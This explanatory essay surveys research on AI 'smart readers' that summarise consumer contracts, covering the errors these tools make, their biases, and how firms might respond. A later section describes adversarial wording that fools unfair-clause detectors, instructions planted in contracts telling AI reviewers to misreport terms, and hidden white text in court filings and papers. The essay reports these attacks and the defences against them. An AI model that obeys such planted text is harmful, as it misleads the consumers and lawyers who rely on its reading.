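# Arbel and Becher on the risks of AI tools that read consumer contracts

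## What smart readers are and what the authors expect of them

A smart reader is a tool that uses a language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots, to read, explain and rate contracts, disclosures and privacy policies for its user. The name comes from two law professors, Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama and Shmuel (or Samuel) Becher of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. Their article *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, published in the George Washington Law Review in 2022, describes what such tools can do, what could go wrong, and how contract law and consumer policy would need to change.

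Arbel and Becher came to the subject early. *With Online Terms of Service, What Happens When You Click 'Agree'?* (Solomon 2021), a message to a mailing list, included the abstract of their draft dated December 1, 2020. That was six months after the release of GPT-3, the best known of the models they used, and two years before ChatGPT. The draft dealt with contracts. The published article adds disclosures and privacy policies, and is meant to apply to every area of law that rests on people lacking information.

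### Unread contracts that bind all the same

Consumers rarely read standard terms before they accept them, which contract scholars call the no-reading problem. Even legal experts skip them. *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (Benoliel and Becher, 2019) cites a survey in which 57% of consumer law professors rarely or never read their own consumer contracts, and a news report in which the Chief Justice of the United States admitted to skipping the fine print. In *The Myth of the 'Opportunity to Read' in Contract Law*, the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar (2008) argues that not reading is sensible. He finds reading dull and slow, but above all pointless, because a customer cannot cross out a bad clause and one who walks away will probably meet a similar contract elsewhere.

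American contract law nevertheless treats people as if they had read their contracts. Under the duty to read, a person who had the chance to read the terms is bound by them. According to Benoliel and Becher, this means that the terms hold even if the customer never looked at them, that failure to read is no ground for voiding the contract, and that it does not count as the sort of mistake that would let a court rewrite the document to match what the parties meant. A federal appeals court held in 1989 that "It is no defense to say, 'I did not read what I was signing'." Samuel Williston, whose treatise Ben-Shahar cites, thought that the rule bound even a person who could not read, because such a person had a duty to ask someone else to read or explain the document.

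Courts soften the rule. They may refuse to enforce a grossly exploitative term as unconscionable. In insurance cases, they may interpret an obscure clause as a reasonable person who had not read it would expect. A firm that gives an express warranty cannot take back the implied one in the fine print. But Ben-Shahar says that these doctrines help only in a small set of cases and that most unread terms stay enforceable.

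Although customers have a duty to read their contracts, firms have no general obligation to make them readable, and the plain-language laws that some states have are narrow. Benoliel and Becher ran standard readability tests on the sign-up agreements of 500 popular American websites and found an average level comparable to that of academic journals. Arbel has since moved somewhat away from this criticism. In a later study, *The Readability of Contracts* (2023), he calls it a myth that Americans cannot read past an eighth-grade level, and wants reformers to attend to market dynamics and truly vulnerable groups instead of readability scores. If he is right, smart readers are more valuable for helping people compare contracts than for simplifying the wording.

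Together, the two explain why terms drift in the firm's favour. A firm that offers a generous refund clause pays for it but wins no customers, since nobody sees the clause. A rival with a harsh clause saves money, loses no sales, and can count on a court to enforce it. Simkovic and Furth-Matzkin (2023) describe the possible result as a "lemons" problem, after the economists' example of the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will not pay extra for good ones, so the good ones disappear.

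Some bad terms probably come from mindless copying. Hoffman, in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*, raises the possibility that much of the mess in consumer contracts has built up this way, while insisting that firms still try to reduce the claims against them. Whether bad terms are copied or deliberate, a firm whose customers never read its contracts has little reason to fix them. Ben-Shahar accepts that boilerplate is at times oppressive, but thinks the typical non-reader does quite well out of the arrangement, saving time and paying low prices.

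### Four capabilities and one tablet

Arbel and Becher claim that smart readers can simplify legal language, personalize it, interpret it and benchmark it. Personalizing means fitting the explanation to the user. In *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), their short essay for a wider public in The Regulatory Review, a curious teenager gets one version and a sophisticated adult gets another. Stacy-Ann Elvy, who reviewed their article for the online journal Jotwell in November 2022, adds that the tool could take account of a user's cognitive, linguistic and cultural patterns. Interpreting means answering questions about what a term means, and the user can ask for concrete examples of what a clause might lead to.

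Benchmarking is the most ambitious of the four. The tool scores a contract or privacy policy, compares it with the industry average, and points to competitors with better terms. Ben-Shahar similarly suggested in 2008 that contracts be rated the way the Zagat guides rate restaurants. Engineers were working on the idea too. *PrivacyCheck v3* (2021) criticized existing privacy tools because they mostly summarized one policy at a time and could not tell users how it compared with competitors' policies or the sector average. Unlike a summary, which needs only the document itself, a score requires many documents and a judgment about which terms are good. Buyers may differ on that judgment, since some would gladly give up the right to sue for a lower price and others would not.

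Arbel and Becher's example shows simplification and interpretation on a small scale. Someone is about to buy a tablet, and the licence agreement contains a 108-word clause headed "Controlling Law and Severability". The buyer clicks once and gets a two-sentence explanation from the model. The buyer then asks what "severability" means and gets a third sentence, which brings the model's answers to 61 words.

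| What the clause provides | What the model returned | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| California law governs the licence, excluding California's conflict-of-law principles | California law applies | The exclusion |
| The United Nations convention on international sales of goods does not apply | Nothing | The whole provision |
| For a consumer based in the United Kingdom, the law of the place of residence governs | For a person who lives in the UK, the law of that country applies | The restriction to consumers |
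| If a court finds part of the licence unenforceable, the rest stays in force | The same, once the buyer asked | Nothing of substance |

The missing references to conflict-of-law principles and the UN convention hardly matter to a family buying one tablet, but they might matter a good deal to a shop importing fifty. Conflict-of-law principles are the rules a court uses to decide which place's law governs a dispute. The firm excludes them so that California's own rules cannot lead a court to apply another state's law. The UN convention supplies default rules for sales of goods across borders, but it generally does not cover things people buy for personal use.

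The answer in the third row is wrong for some users, not merely short. A self-employed designer in Leeds who wants the tablet for work could conclude that English law applies, when the clause may well make California law apply instead. In the last row, the model explained severability accurately, but only because the buyer had noticed the word in the heading and asked about it. Nothing in the first answer would have prompted a question about the UN convention.

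### The hopeful case

Most people who accept a phone contract or sign up to a website would never pay a lawyer to look at it, so without an imperfect explanation they would usually have none. The article's claim that smart readers can close some of the gaps in access to justice rests mainly on this. In a later paper, *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher report that newer models cut the length of contracts by 66.9% and reading time by 14 minutes and 41 seconds, and turned college-level text into something a fifth-grader could read.

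Smart readers also let consumers shop for terms. At present, a buyer who wants to compare the privacy policies of five fitness apps has to read all five, and still won't know what is normal in the industry. With a score for each policy, the comparison takes about as long as glancing at customer reviews. Firms might then have to compete on terms as they do on price. Arbel and Becher call this "term competition", and according to Elvy's Jotwell review, they contend that it could arise in certain markets even if most consumers never use the tools.

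That last step follows the pattern of an older idea, the informed-minority argument. Suppose a firm earns $20 on each of 1,000 customers, and a harsh refund clause would save it another $1 per customer. The firm uses the same contract for everyone. Customers who know about the clause go to a rival, and the rest stay.

- With 40 informed customers, the firm keeps 960 and earns $21 on each, or $20,160. That beats the $20,000 it would make without the clause, so the clause stays.
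- With 50 informed customers, it keeps 950 and earns $19,950. The clause now costs more than it saves, and the firm drops it for everyone, including the 950 who never knew it was there.

If the firm earns *m* per customer and the clause saves it *s*, the informed share of customers has to exceed *s*/(*m* + *s*), here about 4.8%. This threshold rises with the value of the clause. If the clause saved $10 per customer, the threshold would be a third. An informed minority can therefore deter minor abuses far more easily than lucrative ones, but only if a rival offers something better and the firm cannot treat informed customers separately. The second condition is harder to assume once firms can guess who uses a smart reader.

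It is doubtful that such a minority exists today. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen observe that opponents of regulation had relied heavily on the argument with almost no systematic evidence, and they set out to count how many buyers read software licences. Benoliel and Becher summarise the answer as virtually none. Ben-Shahar's guess, which he meant to be optimistic, was that one person in a thousand is a motivated reader. That is 0.1%, far below 4.8%.

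Arbel and Shapira (2020), in *Consumer Activism*, call the informed minority the most influential account of how consumers discipline sellers. In the fuller text of their abstract, which the law blog barnoldlaw reproduced in *Consumer Activism* (2020), they concede that recent studies cast doubt on whether a critical mass of readers exists. Smart readers might create one. If reading takes a click, the informed share could rise from a fraction of a percent to several percent, even if people like reading contracts no more than they do now.

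### Will anyone use them?

In The Regulatory Review, Arbel and Becher acknowledge that consumers may not use smart readers even if the tools are free. Ben-Shahar's reasons people don't read contracts suggest why. A smart reader addresses the boredom, the jargon and the time involved, but it does much less about the pointlessness of reading, since a customer who learns that a clause is bad still cannot negotiate it away. Only benchmarking helps with that, and only where a competitor offers better terms.

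Two further obstacles are that consumers are over-optimistic that nothing will go wrong and are tempted to let other people do the reading, according to a separate Jotwell review of Benoliel and Becher's readability study. The second is a problem for the informed-minority argument, because the better a small group of users protects everyone else, the less reason anyone has to join it.

Evidence on actual use is thin. Researchers are still building the tools. Huang, August and Sundaram (2025), for example, developed TermSight for terms of service, starting from a study of 20 people. In Kiplinger's *I Let AI Read Privacy Policies for Me. Here's What I Learned*, a writer tried an AI recap, reasoning that a few minutes with one might be better than not reading at all. Not reading is the right comparison, but one journalist on assignment is little evidence of what shoppers do at a checkout. General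 chatbots have removed one hurdle that existed in 2020, because people no longer have to find and install a special app.

### The tension in the argument

Arbel and Becher write, in a passage Elvy quotes, that legal interventions in favour of consumers are often "couched in the no-reading problem", the premise that people do not read their contracts. According to Elvy, they think smart readers may soon make that justification obsolete, though other market failures would still call for intervention. But in their abstract they warn that the tools might lead judges and policymakers "to relax their guard prematurely".

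Existing doctrine would make that mistake easy. Williston's version of the duty to read already included a duty to ask someone to explain the document, and an app can do that very cheaply. Ben-Shahar objected to the duty mainly because of the effort it demands. He thought it reasonable to expect people to read a short warning on a medicine packet, but not to study pages of boilerplate. A free summary weakens that objection. A court could conclude that a customer with a phone has no excuse for not understanding the contract, even if the customer never used the phone to check it.

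A smart reader's summary comes from what Arbel and Becher call a black-box model, whose workings users cannot inspect, and they warn that sophisticated parties can exploit it. The firm that drafts the contract has the money and staff to test its wording against the popular tools before any customer sees it. Under the duty to read, the contract still binds a customer who has seen only the tool's answer.

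## Mistakes and bias in the tools

A smart reader can mislead its user even if the firm has done nothing to deceive it. "Mistakes are inevitable", Arbel and Becher wrote in The Regulatory Review, and they did not think the technology justified completely abandoning existing legal safeguards. But a tool that makes mistakes may still be worth having. According to a machine-written summary of their article, posted on Arbel's website (Arbel 2022), they would weigh the tool's errors against those people make.

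Consumer contracts usually have no human reader to compare with the tool. Kolt (2022), in *Predicting Consumer Contracts*, cites a count by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, who found that between 0.05% and 0.22% of software shoppers opened the licence agreement. A smart reader is better than not reading at all as long as a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer, which is true for many clauses but not all.

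According to the same summary, Arbel and Becher distinguish between isolated and correlated errors. An isolated error affects one user on one occasion, perhaps because of how that person phrased a question. A correlated error recurs for every user of a tool, or in several tools at once. The difference matters a good deal for the informed-minority argument. In the earlier example, a firm with 1,000 customers gains $1 on each from a harsh refund clause and has to drop the clause once 48 of them leave. Suppose 60 of those customers use smart readers that miss one clause in ten.

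- If the errors are isolated, about six of the 60 miss the refund clause. The other 54 leave, and the firm drops it.
- If the errors are correlated, all 60 miss the same one clause in ten. When that is the refund clause, nobody leaves and the firm keeps it.

The error rate is 10% whether or not the errors are correlated. One advantage of correlated errors is that a single test can expose them and a single update can correct them for everybody.

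### What the authors' own test found

Arbel and Becher tested the models on real contracts in *How Smart are Smart Readers?*. They posted the study in June 2023, and Cambridge University Press published it online as a handbook chapter in February 2025. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they used.

These details come from another machine-written summary on Arbel's website. Arbel and Becher ran consumer contracts from companies such as Netflix and Google through several models, including versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Because the models could take in only so much text at once, the two researchers built their own smart reader. Their prompt, which they revised several times, asked for shorter and simpler text that lost no information and kept the necessary legal concepts. They then measured length, reading time, difficult words and reading level. For a closer look, they had GPT-4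 simplify individual clauses and compared the results with the originals.

Average reading time fell from 20 minutes and 45 seconds to about six minutes, and the number of difficult words fell by 61%. The published figure for the cut in length is 66.9%, but an earlier abstract, which the advocacy group Public Citizen reproduced on its blog, put it at 49%. Neither version explains the change. Output length varied widely between models even with similar prompts, so a different mix of models could probably account for it. Arbel and Becher also gave a firmer assurance about lost information when they reported the larger cut. The earlier abstract says the models worked "without compromising too much of the essential information", while the later one says they did so "without considerably compromising" it.

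Only the best model, Claude-001, achieved the fifth-grade reading level that both abstracts present as a general result. It lowered the reading level by 5.6 school grades, to 5.4, while the average improvement across models was 1.47 grades. If Claude-001 started from the same contracts as the others, the originals were at about grade 11 and the average simplified version was at about grade 9.5, which is high-school level. Some models made the contracts harder to read, although they were prompted to make them easier.

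Arbel and Becher also listed 11 "traps" for unwary consumers in Spotify's terms and checked whether ChatGPT-Turbo and Claude had addressed them. Both models caught most of the traps but did not miss the same ones. This is a reason to run a contract through two tools, but doing so helps only if the tools keep missing different things. The summary also raises the possibility that language models systematically miss certain types of information.

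### The refund that disappeared

GPT-4 left out an important limit when it rewrote Netflix's cancellation terms. The original says that payments are non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law", so Netflix must still give refunds where the law requires them. GPT-4's version said that Netflix was unable to refund payments, which is wrong in those cases.

The simplified clause was only 16% shorter than the original and easier to read, at a sixth- or seventh-grade level. Yet it can leave customers worse off than reading nothing, because those who trust it won't ask for a refund they might have received. The original wording doesn't help ordinary people much either, since few know what the applicable law permits. A useful summary would state that Netflix gives no refunds unless the law where the customer lives requires them, and then state whether that law does.

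Other simplified clauses had problems of their own:

| Clause | Gain in length or readability | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, changes to the agreement | 26% fewer words, eighth-grade level | Implied that the firm can change terms entirely on its own, although a change takes effect only if the firm communicates it |
| Wall Street Journal, arbitration | From doctoral to eighth-grade level | Left out the customer's right to complain to state or federal agencies, and made arbitration less prominent |
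| Airbnb, data from third parties | 50% fewer words, sixth- or seventh-grade level | Left out the sharing of friend lists, and could mislead users about their consent to background checks |
| Amazon, risk of loss | Modest | Said that goods belong to the buyer once the carrier has them, but did not make clear that the buyer bears the loss if delivery fails |

The Amazon summary is accurate but incomplete. A buyer could easily mistake early ownership for good news, when in practice it means the buyer bears the loss if a parcel goes missing on the way. Elvy, reviewing the 2022 article for Jotwell, lists this kind of oversimplification among the risks Arbel and Becher foresaw, because it can leave consumers understanding less than before.

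### Obeying terms that no court would enforce

The Netflix error can lead to what Arbel and Becher call overcompliance, or obeying a term that a court would not enforce. The problem predates smart readers. In *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) writes that most people without legal training think they are bound by whatever they agree to, however unfair or unlawful. Courts can refuse to enforce terms that conflict with statutes, regulations or the common law, but firms include such terms anyway and benefit when customers who do not know this comply.

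A smart reader can mislead consumers even when it summarizes a contract accurately. For example, a gym contract might say that members can never cancel, even though state law lets them cancel with a month's notice. "You cannot cancel" is a faithful summary of the clause and would pass any test that compares summaries with contracts, but it is bad advice. A member who had never seen the clause might simply have sent in a cancellation. To prevent this, the tool has to check the contract against the law where the user lives, which is much harder than rewriting it in plain English.

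A benchmark called CLAUSE tests something close to that skill. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used language models to plant flaws in contracts from two existing research collections, producing more than 7,500 altered documents. Some flaws made one part of a contract contradict another, and others made the contract conflict with outside law. The researchers then asked four models whether each document contained a discrepancy and, in harder tasks, to locate the flaw, explain it and cite the law.

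On contracts from the larger collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized more than 90% of the flawed documents in every category, but its overall accuracy was below 50%, evidently because it also flagged most of the sound ones. GPT-4o-mini also made the opposite error, missing about half of the flawed documents in most categories. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that models often miss subtle errors and have even more trouble explaining the legal basis for them. A consumer tool that behaved like Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag most contracts, including sound ones, and its users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

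These results are weak evidence about the best current tools. The other two models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, so the benchmark covered mostly small, cheap systems that were already behind the leading ones in 2025. But a free app that has to read millions of contracts may well run on a small, cheap model.

### What a readability score can't measure

Much of the good news in Arbel and Becher's test consists of readability scores. The best known, Flesch-Kincaid, estimates the school grade a reader needs:

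grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula does not measure meaning. "We always give refunds" and "We never give refunds" each have four words and six syllables, so both get a grade of 3.7. A model can therefore lower a contract's grade, making it look easier to read, by cutting a long qualification, even one that protects the customer.

Arbel and Becher acknowledged in the study that critics consider such readability tests unreliable and easy to manipulate. Arbel's later work goes further, and a review in Jotwell describes it as a sharp attack on the "conceit" that a text's formal features reliably show how readable it is. His position is a little awkward, because he also relied mainly on Flesch scores as useful proxies for difficulty when he analysed more than 1.2 million contracts.

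Hoffman reports Arbel's finding that consumer contracts are on average about as readable as magazine articles and online news. If the readability scores are any guide, the time saved is the more important result, since a person who can follow a contract may still not want to spend 20 minutes on it. Neither the scores nor the minutes saved measure whether the summary is right. Somebody has to check that by comparing it with the contract and the law, clause by clause, as Arbel and Becher did for a handful of clauses.

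### Bias inside the model

In the abstract of the 2022 article, Arbel and Becher warn of "contractual bias and discrimination". A firm discriminates when it gives worse terms to people who do not use smart readers, which can happen even if the tools work perfectly. A model is biased if it tends to err in one direction or serves some users worse than others, and this could harm customers who all have the same contract. Personalization could cause such bias, since a tool that classed someone as unsophisticated could give that person a less detailed explanation of the same clause.

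Kolt looked for bias in the substance of the answers by testing GPT-3 on a new set of questions about websites' terms of service. It did poorly on certain questions about provisions that favour consumers, which suggested to him that it might have an anti-consumer bias. A shopper using such a tool could wrongly conclude that they lack a right the contract plainly grants. Kolt called his results preliminary, and GPT-3 is now obsolete.

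In Arbel and Becher's test, the Netflix and Wall Street Journal summaries understated customers' rights. But other simplified clauses suggested that the user had to actively consent when the contract didn't require it, which made the contract look better than it was. There are too few clauses to establish a bias in either direction.

Kolt also found, perhaps more importantly in the long run, that GPT-3's performance changed a great deal with the wording of the question but surprisingly little with the wording of the contract. One plausible reason is that the model was relying partly on what such contracts usually contain, which would work well for ordinary terms but badly for unusual ones.

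### When every model misses the same contract

Much newer models show a similar bias towards what is usual. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman studied whether models could help courts when a contract does not cover the point in dispute. They took real agreements, hid a clause, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. In one case, an injured worker hires a law firm for a share of any recovery, then accepts the employer's settlement offer without telling the lawyers. The hidden clause gave the lawyers their full share anyway.

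Across three such cases, 465 members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges did so 59% of the time. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 88%. The models still scored 68% when the researchers gave them only the contract's title, so a large part of their success came from knowing how such deals normally go. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, the models' accuracy fell to 60%.

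In a case about surplus bottles, a follow-up question asked what price the manufacturer could charge for bottles the buyer no longer wanted. In all 84 runs where the models had answered the main question correctly, they got the follow-up wrong, and in 81 of those they gave the same wrong answer, the contract price. Arbel and Hoffman think the price list near the start of the agreement drew the models away from the less obvious rule in the hidden clause.

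The researchers then repeated the exercise with 119 recent commercial contracts. The six models were right 87% of the time. All six were right on 87 of the contracts, and all six were wrong on five. If each model had an independent 13% chance of error on every contract, the chance of all six being wrong on even one contract would be less than one in a thousand. Those five contracts accounted for 30 wrong answers, about a third of the total.

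In an exploratory audit that used a model, the researchers classed all five hidden clauses as reversing a conventional market or legal default. One let a licence holder transfer its rights to any third party without the owner's consent. Over the whole sample, the models recovered 94% of the clauses that followed the default and 60% of those that departed from it. A consumer who asked a second model to check the first would get the least help with the unusual clauses, which are the ones consumers most need to see when comparison shopping.

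The experiment can't give an error rate for smart readers, though, because its contracts were negotiated deals, mostly between businesses, and the models had to guess hidden words. A smart reader can read the whole clause, which should make the task much easier. Harsh consumer terms also aren't necessarily unusual, since an entire industry may use them. A more direct test would give several current models the full text of consumer contracts with unusual clauses and count how often they misstate the same clause.

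## How firms could respond, and which consumers could lose

A smart reader can misread even a contract written without such tools in mind. A firm that knows its customers use smart readers can also word the contract to mislead the tool, draft terms that leave it little to report, gain influence over the tool itself, or reserve its good terms for customers who have one. Arbel and Becher warned of misleading wording and unequal terms in their 2022 article, and in a later study they also warned of terms drafted to leave the tool little to report.

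### Wording that misleads the model

In an adversarial attack, a firm uses wording or hidden content that makes a model misread a text without changing the text's legal effect. Arbel and Becher describe such attacks as "a method of exploiting the statistical nature of machine learning models", in a passage that Elvy quotes in her Jotwell review. Elvy adds that attacks could distort a contract's industry score as well as the explanation a user gets.

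A very simple detector of unfair terms might learn from examples which words tend to appear in unfair clauses and which in harmless ones. Suppose "not liable" adds three points to a clause's score, and the detector issues a warning at two. "Request", "notice" and "email" appear mostly in harmless clauses, so each subtracts half a point. If the firm adds "We will confirm any request or notice by email" to its liability clause, the score falls to 1.5 and the warning disappears, even though the customer still can't sue. Large language models are far more complicated, but they also learn from patterns in text, and some of those patterns have little to do with legal effect.

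A firm that does this is hard to catch. The added sentence is ordinary and has an innocent explanation, and outsiders see only the published version. Because the model is a black box, even someone who suspects the sentence will struggle to prove what it was for.

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, carried out such an attack in the laboratory. They took the terms of service of 100 online platforms, in which legal experts had labelled each clause fair or unfair, and trained a detector on some of them. They then used a search procedure to look for short strings of text that would make the detector classify any unfair clause as fair when added to it. Adding one string of eight words and word fragments cut the detector's accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%.

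That search relied on the detector's inner workings, which a firm could not normally see. A cruder attack needed only the public training data. The researchers picked eight words typical of fair clauses and inserted them into unfair ones, and accuracy still fell to about 60%.

The strings were not subtle, though. Xu and colleagues asked 19 people they knew to pick out the altered sentence from a set of four, and participants spotted the strings with word fragments or special symbols more than 90% of the time. Strings of whole words were generally harder to find, but they too made little grammatical sense. The detector was clearly fragile, but a firm that exploited it by putting nonsense in a liability clause might have made the clause ineffective, because courts often read an ambiguous clause against the firm that drafted it.

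### Text addressed to the AI

Firms can also attack chatbots more directly by putting instructions for the model in the contract, which security researchers call prompt injection. This is possible because the model receives the contract and the user's question as a single stream of text.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested defences against text planted in contracts to mislead AI reviewers. They did this for the contract-review company Ivo AI, using commercial contracts. Some of the planted passages were instructions to any AI reviewer to record, falsely, that the contract contained no service-level commitments. Others contained no instructions, only the claim that lawyers for both sides had already settled the question.

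Eleven off-the-shelf filters did badly. Two flagged all 510 unaltered contracts from a public collection, while another flagged none but was no better than chance at telling doctored contracts from the originals. General-purpose language models did much better when the researchers asked them to look for manipulation. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms and rated contracts with planted instructions as more suspicious than the clean originals essentially every time. It was worse at catching the claims that a question was already settled, and caught fewer of them than a smaller, cheaper model did. Heimann and colleagues expect a sophisticated drafter to prefer this kind of claim.

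Heimann and colleagues did not measure how often the planted text changed the answer to a consumer's ordinary question, such as "Can I get a refund?", which doesn't ask the model to look for manipulation. They also left out text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white page.

People hide such text in other documents too. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for finding it, reports examples in CVs, academic preprints and theses. Kancelaria Skarbiec's *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026), an essay from a Polish law firm, describes two court cases. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers for white text that the court's AI tool had detected. In August a Connecticut judge withdrew a plaintiff's electronic filing rights for using tiny white text to ask any AI model to agree with a motion. The judge punished the attempt even though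 the text had no effect, since he had decided the motion from a printed copy.

How well hidden text works seems to depend on its phrasing. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a blunt order to give a positive review, like those some researchers had hidden in their papers. It made no clear difference, because the model's review was already favourable. In another experiment that Kancelaria Skarbiec describes, the hidden text was phrased as the user's own preference for a high score, and GPT-4o's average rating of 26 rejected papers rose from 7.93 to 9.79 out of ten.

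None of these documents was a consumer contract, and Heimann and colleagues write that there are few documented real-world cases of prompt injection against AI contract review. A firm would also be taking a considerable risk, because any customer could expose the hidden text by copying the page into a text editor.

Slanted wording that anyone can read is safer for the firm. Robert Nogacki, who wrote the Skarbiec essay, worries most about phrases such as "in accordance with generally accepted practice", which lawyers skim over but a model may treat as evidence that the clause is fair. He admits that no controlled experiment has tested this on contracts. His indirect evidence includes a study that attached a fake reference to the worse of two answers. This changed GPT-4's preference in 4% to 9% of cases when the answers clearly differed in quality, but in 40% when they were close. If contracts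 work the same way, flattering language could get a borderline clause past the tool, but not an outrageous one. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and choosing between two answers is a different task from explaining a clause.

### Drafting around the tools

Firms could profit from obscure terms long before language models existed. According to the summary on Arbel's website, *How Smart are Smart Readers?* calls this the HIDE strategy, for terms that are "Hardly Interpretable but Dependably Enforceable". Customers won't leave over a clause they can't understand, but the firm gains nothing unless a court can understand it. Smart readers threaten this strategy, and Arbel and Becher warn that firms might respond by drafting contracts in ways that get around the tools.

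Spotify's terms illustrate the difficulty, whether or not anyone intended it. They make uninstalling the service a dissatisfied user's only remedy, but also cap Spotify's liability at the greater of $30 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. A user may well wonder whether they could recover any money. In Arbel and Becher's test, the simplified version was slightly longer than the original and changed its legal meaning.

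In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman describes two ways contracts could change when customers use AI to dispute a firm's terms. They could become more detailed, because customers can now easily attack any ambiguity and firms can have an AI look for weak points in a draft. Or they could become vaguer, because AI is best at attacking explicit rules. Vague contracts would make smart readers less useful. "Cancellation costs $80" is easy to explain and compare, but "We may charge a reasonable cancellation fee" could mean $10 or $200, so even an accurate summary would tell the customer very little.

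In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman consider what happens if courts accept a model's prediction as evidence of what a missing term would have been. They expect sophisticated parties to add "Choice of Model" clauses, which name the model and how to query it. The parties would then have good reason to run the contract through that model before signing. Accidental gaps would become rarer, because both sides could see how the model would fill them. More of the remaining gaps would be deliberate, because a party might like the model's answer, or might dislike it but not want to risk the deal by raising the issue.

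That argument is about commercial deals in which both sides can run the model. In a consumer contract, the firm would probably choose the model and be the only one to test it. If a harsh term is standard in the industry, the firm could leave it out of the contract and rely on the model to supply it later in court, so a smart reader might find nothing to flag. Arbel and Hoffman accept that gap filling by AI may favour firms in consumer cases, but they think it would be cheaper than surveying consumers about their expectations and easier for consumers to contest.

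All this assumes that firms draft with some care, and Hoffman cites evidence that many don't. One source is David Horton's study of 582 arbitration agreements that large companies use with consumers and workers. Some require fees without stating who pays them. Others specify a governing law that is worse for the company itself. Horton blames the complexity of arbitration law, while Hoffman suspects careless copying. Hoffman also cites research on a Washington State law that banned noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival, for anyone earning less than $100,000. Firms could have kept the agreements by giving small raises to workers just under the line, but the researchers found basically no sign that they did.

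A company that forgets to state who pays the arbitrator is unlikely to be testing and revising its refund clause with six chatbots. But copying could spread misleading clauses as easily as badly drafted ones. If one law firm or template company found wording that scored well with chatbots, hundreds of businesses could adopt it without knowing why it worked.

### Owning, paying or blocking the tool

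A firm that can't fool a smart reader might try to buy it, pay its provider or block its access to contracts. This seems to be an addition to Arbel and Becher's argument, since their abstract, Elvy's review and the summary on Arbel's website don't mention ownership, payment or access.

Benchmarking tools are particularly prone to conflicts of interest. A free tool has to earn money somehow, and one that points users to competitors with better terms could easily earn commissions from those competitors. It could then favour the seller that pays most by ranking it higher, without misstating any clause. Because people disagree about which terms are good, the tool's maker could probably justify the ranking.

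The closest real case is Honey, a shopping plug-in for web browsers. Honey can earn a commission when it sends a buyer to a shop, but the commission networks sometimes require it not to claim one when another site has already referred the buyer. Edelman, in *Honey's Dieselgate*, reports that Honey always obeyed this rule on accounts less than 30 days old but could break it on older ones, so a tester who created a new account would have seen nothing wrong. The parallel is loose, because the dispute was about commissions, not contract terms. But a smart reader built the same way could pass accuracy tests run on new accounts and still mislead its regular users.

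A firm could also control access by showing its terms only after the customer logs in, presenting them as an image, or forbidding automated reading. It could offer its own assistant at the checkout and suggest what to ask. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions from law and other fields, and found that good accuracy did not guarantee robust answers when a question was reworded without changing the facts. "Is this the standard refund policy?" may therefore get a more reassuring answer than "What could I lose under this refund policy?"

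### Two contracts for the same product

According to Jotwell, Arbel and Becher expect that businesses could reserve better terms for people who seem likely to use smart readers and compare offers. The tools would then protect their users while leaving worse terms for the people who were supposed to benefit under the informed-minority argument.

Suppose a firm has 100 potential buyers and earns $30 on each. A bad term would bring in another $4 per buyer, but 20 of the 100 use a smart reader and will leave if they see the term.

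| What the firm offers | From the 20 tool users | From the other 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair terms for everyone | $600 | $2,400 | $3,000 |
| The bad term for everyone | $0 | $2,720 | $2,720 |
| Fair terms for tool users, the bad term for the rest | $600 | $2,720 | $3,320 |

If the firm offers every buyer the same contract, it chooses fair terms, and the 80 buyers without a smart reader benefit because the other 20 have one. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can give the 80 the bad term and earn an extra $320 from them. Wider use of the tools wouldn't solve the problem, because even if 95 buyers had a smart reader, the firm would still gain $20 by giving the other five the bad term.

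The firm doesn't need to sort perfectly. It loses $30 whenever it mistakes a tool user for a non-user, because that buyer walks away, but it can misjudge ten of the 20 tool users and still make $3,020. Mistaking a non-user for a tool user costs it only $4. A careful firm would therefore offer the bad term only to buyers who have less than about a 12% chance of using a tool ($4 ÷ $34), and give everyone else fair terms.

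Firms already sort customers in similar ways. A machine-written summary that Arbel (2020) posted describes sellers who use big data to identify and neutralize "nudniks", persistent complainers who help keep sellers honest for everyone. In testimony on an Illinois bill, Consumer Reports (2026) cites July 2024 orders in which the US Federal Trade Commission asked eight companies how they segmented consumers and targeted prices. These examples concern complaints and prices. Sorting people by whether they use a smart reader, and giving them different contracts, is still a prediction.

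The 80 would include plenty of well-off people who are busy, but people with little money for subscriptions, poor English or little experience with AI would probably be overrepresented. Gillis (2025) similarly finds that when lenders charge people according to their willingness to pay, they can exploit vulnerable borrowers, including women and racial minorities, for reasons unrelated to credit risk. According to the summary of the 2022 article on Arbel's website, firms could also use data from smart readers for redlining, which means denying service or good terms to whole areas or groups. Some tool users would end up with the bad term as well. For example, a tenant whose building has only one broadband provider can't switch to another, even with a perfect summary of the contract.

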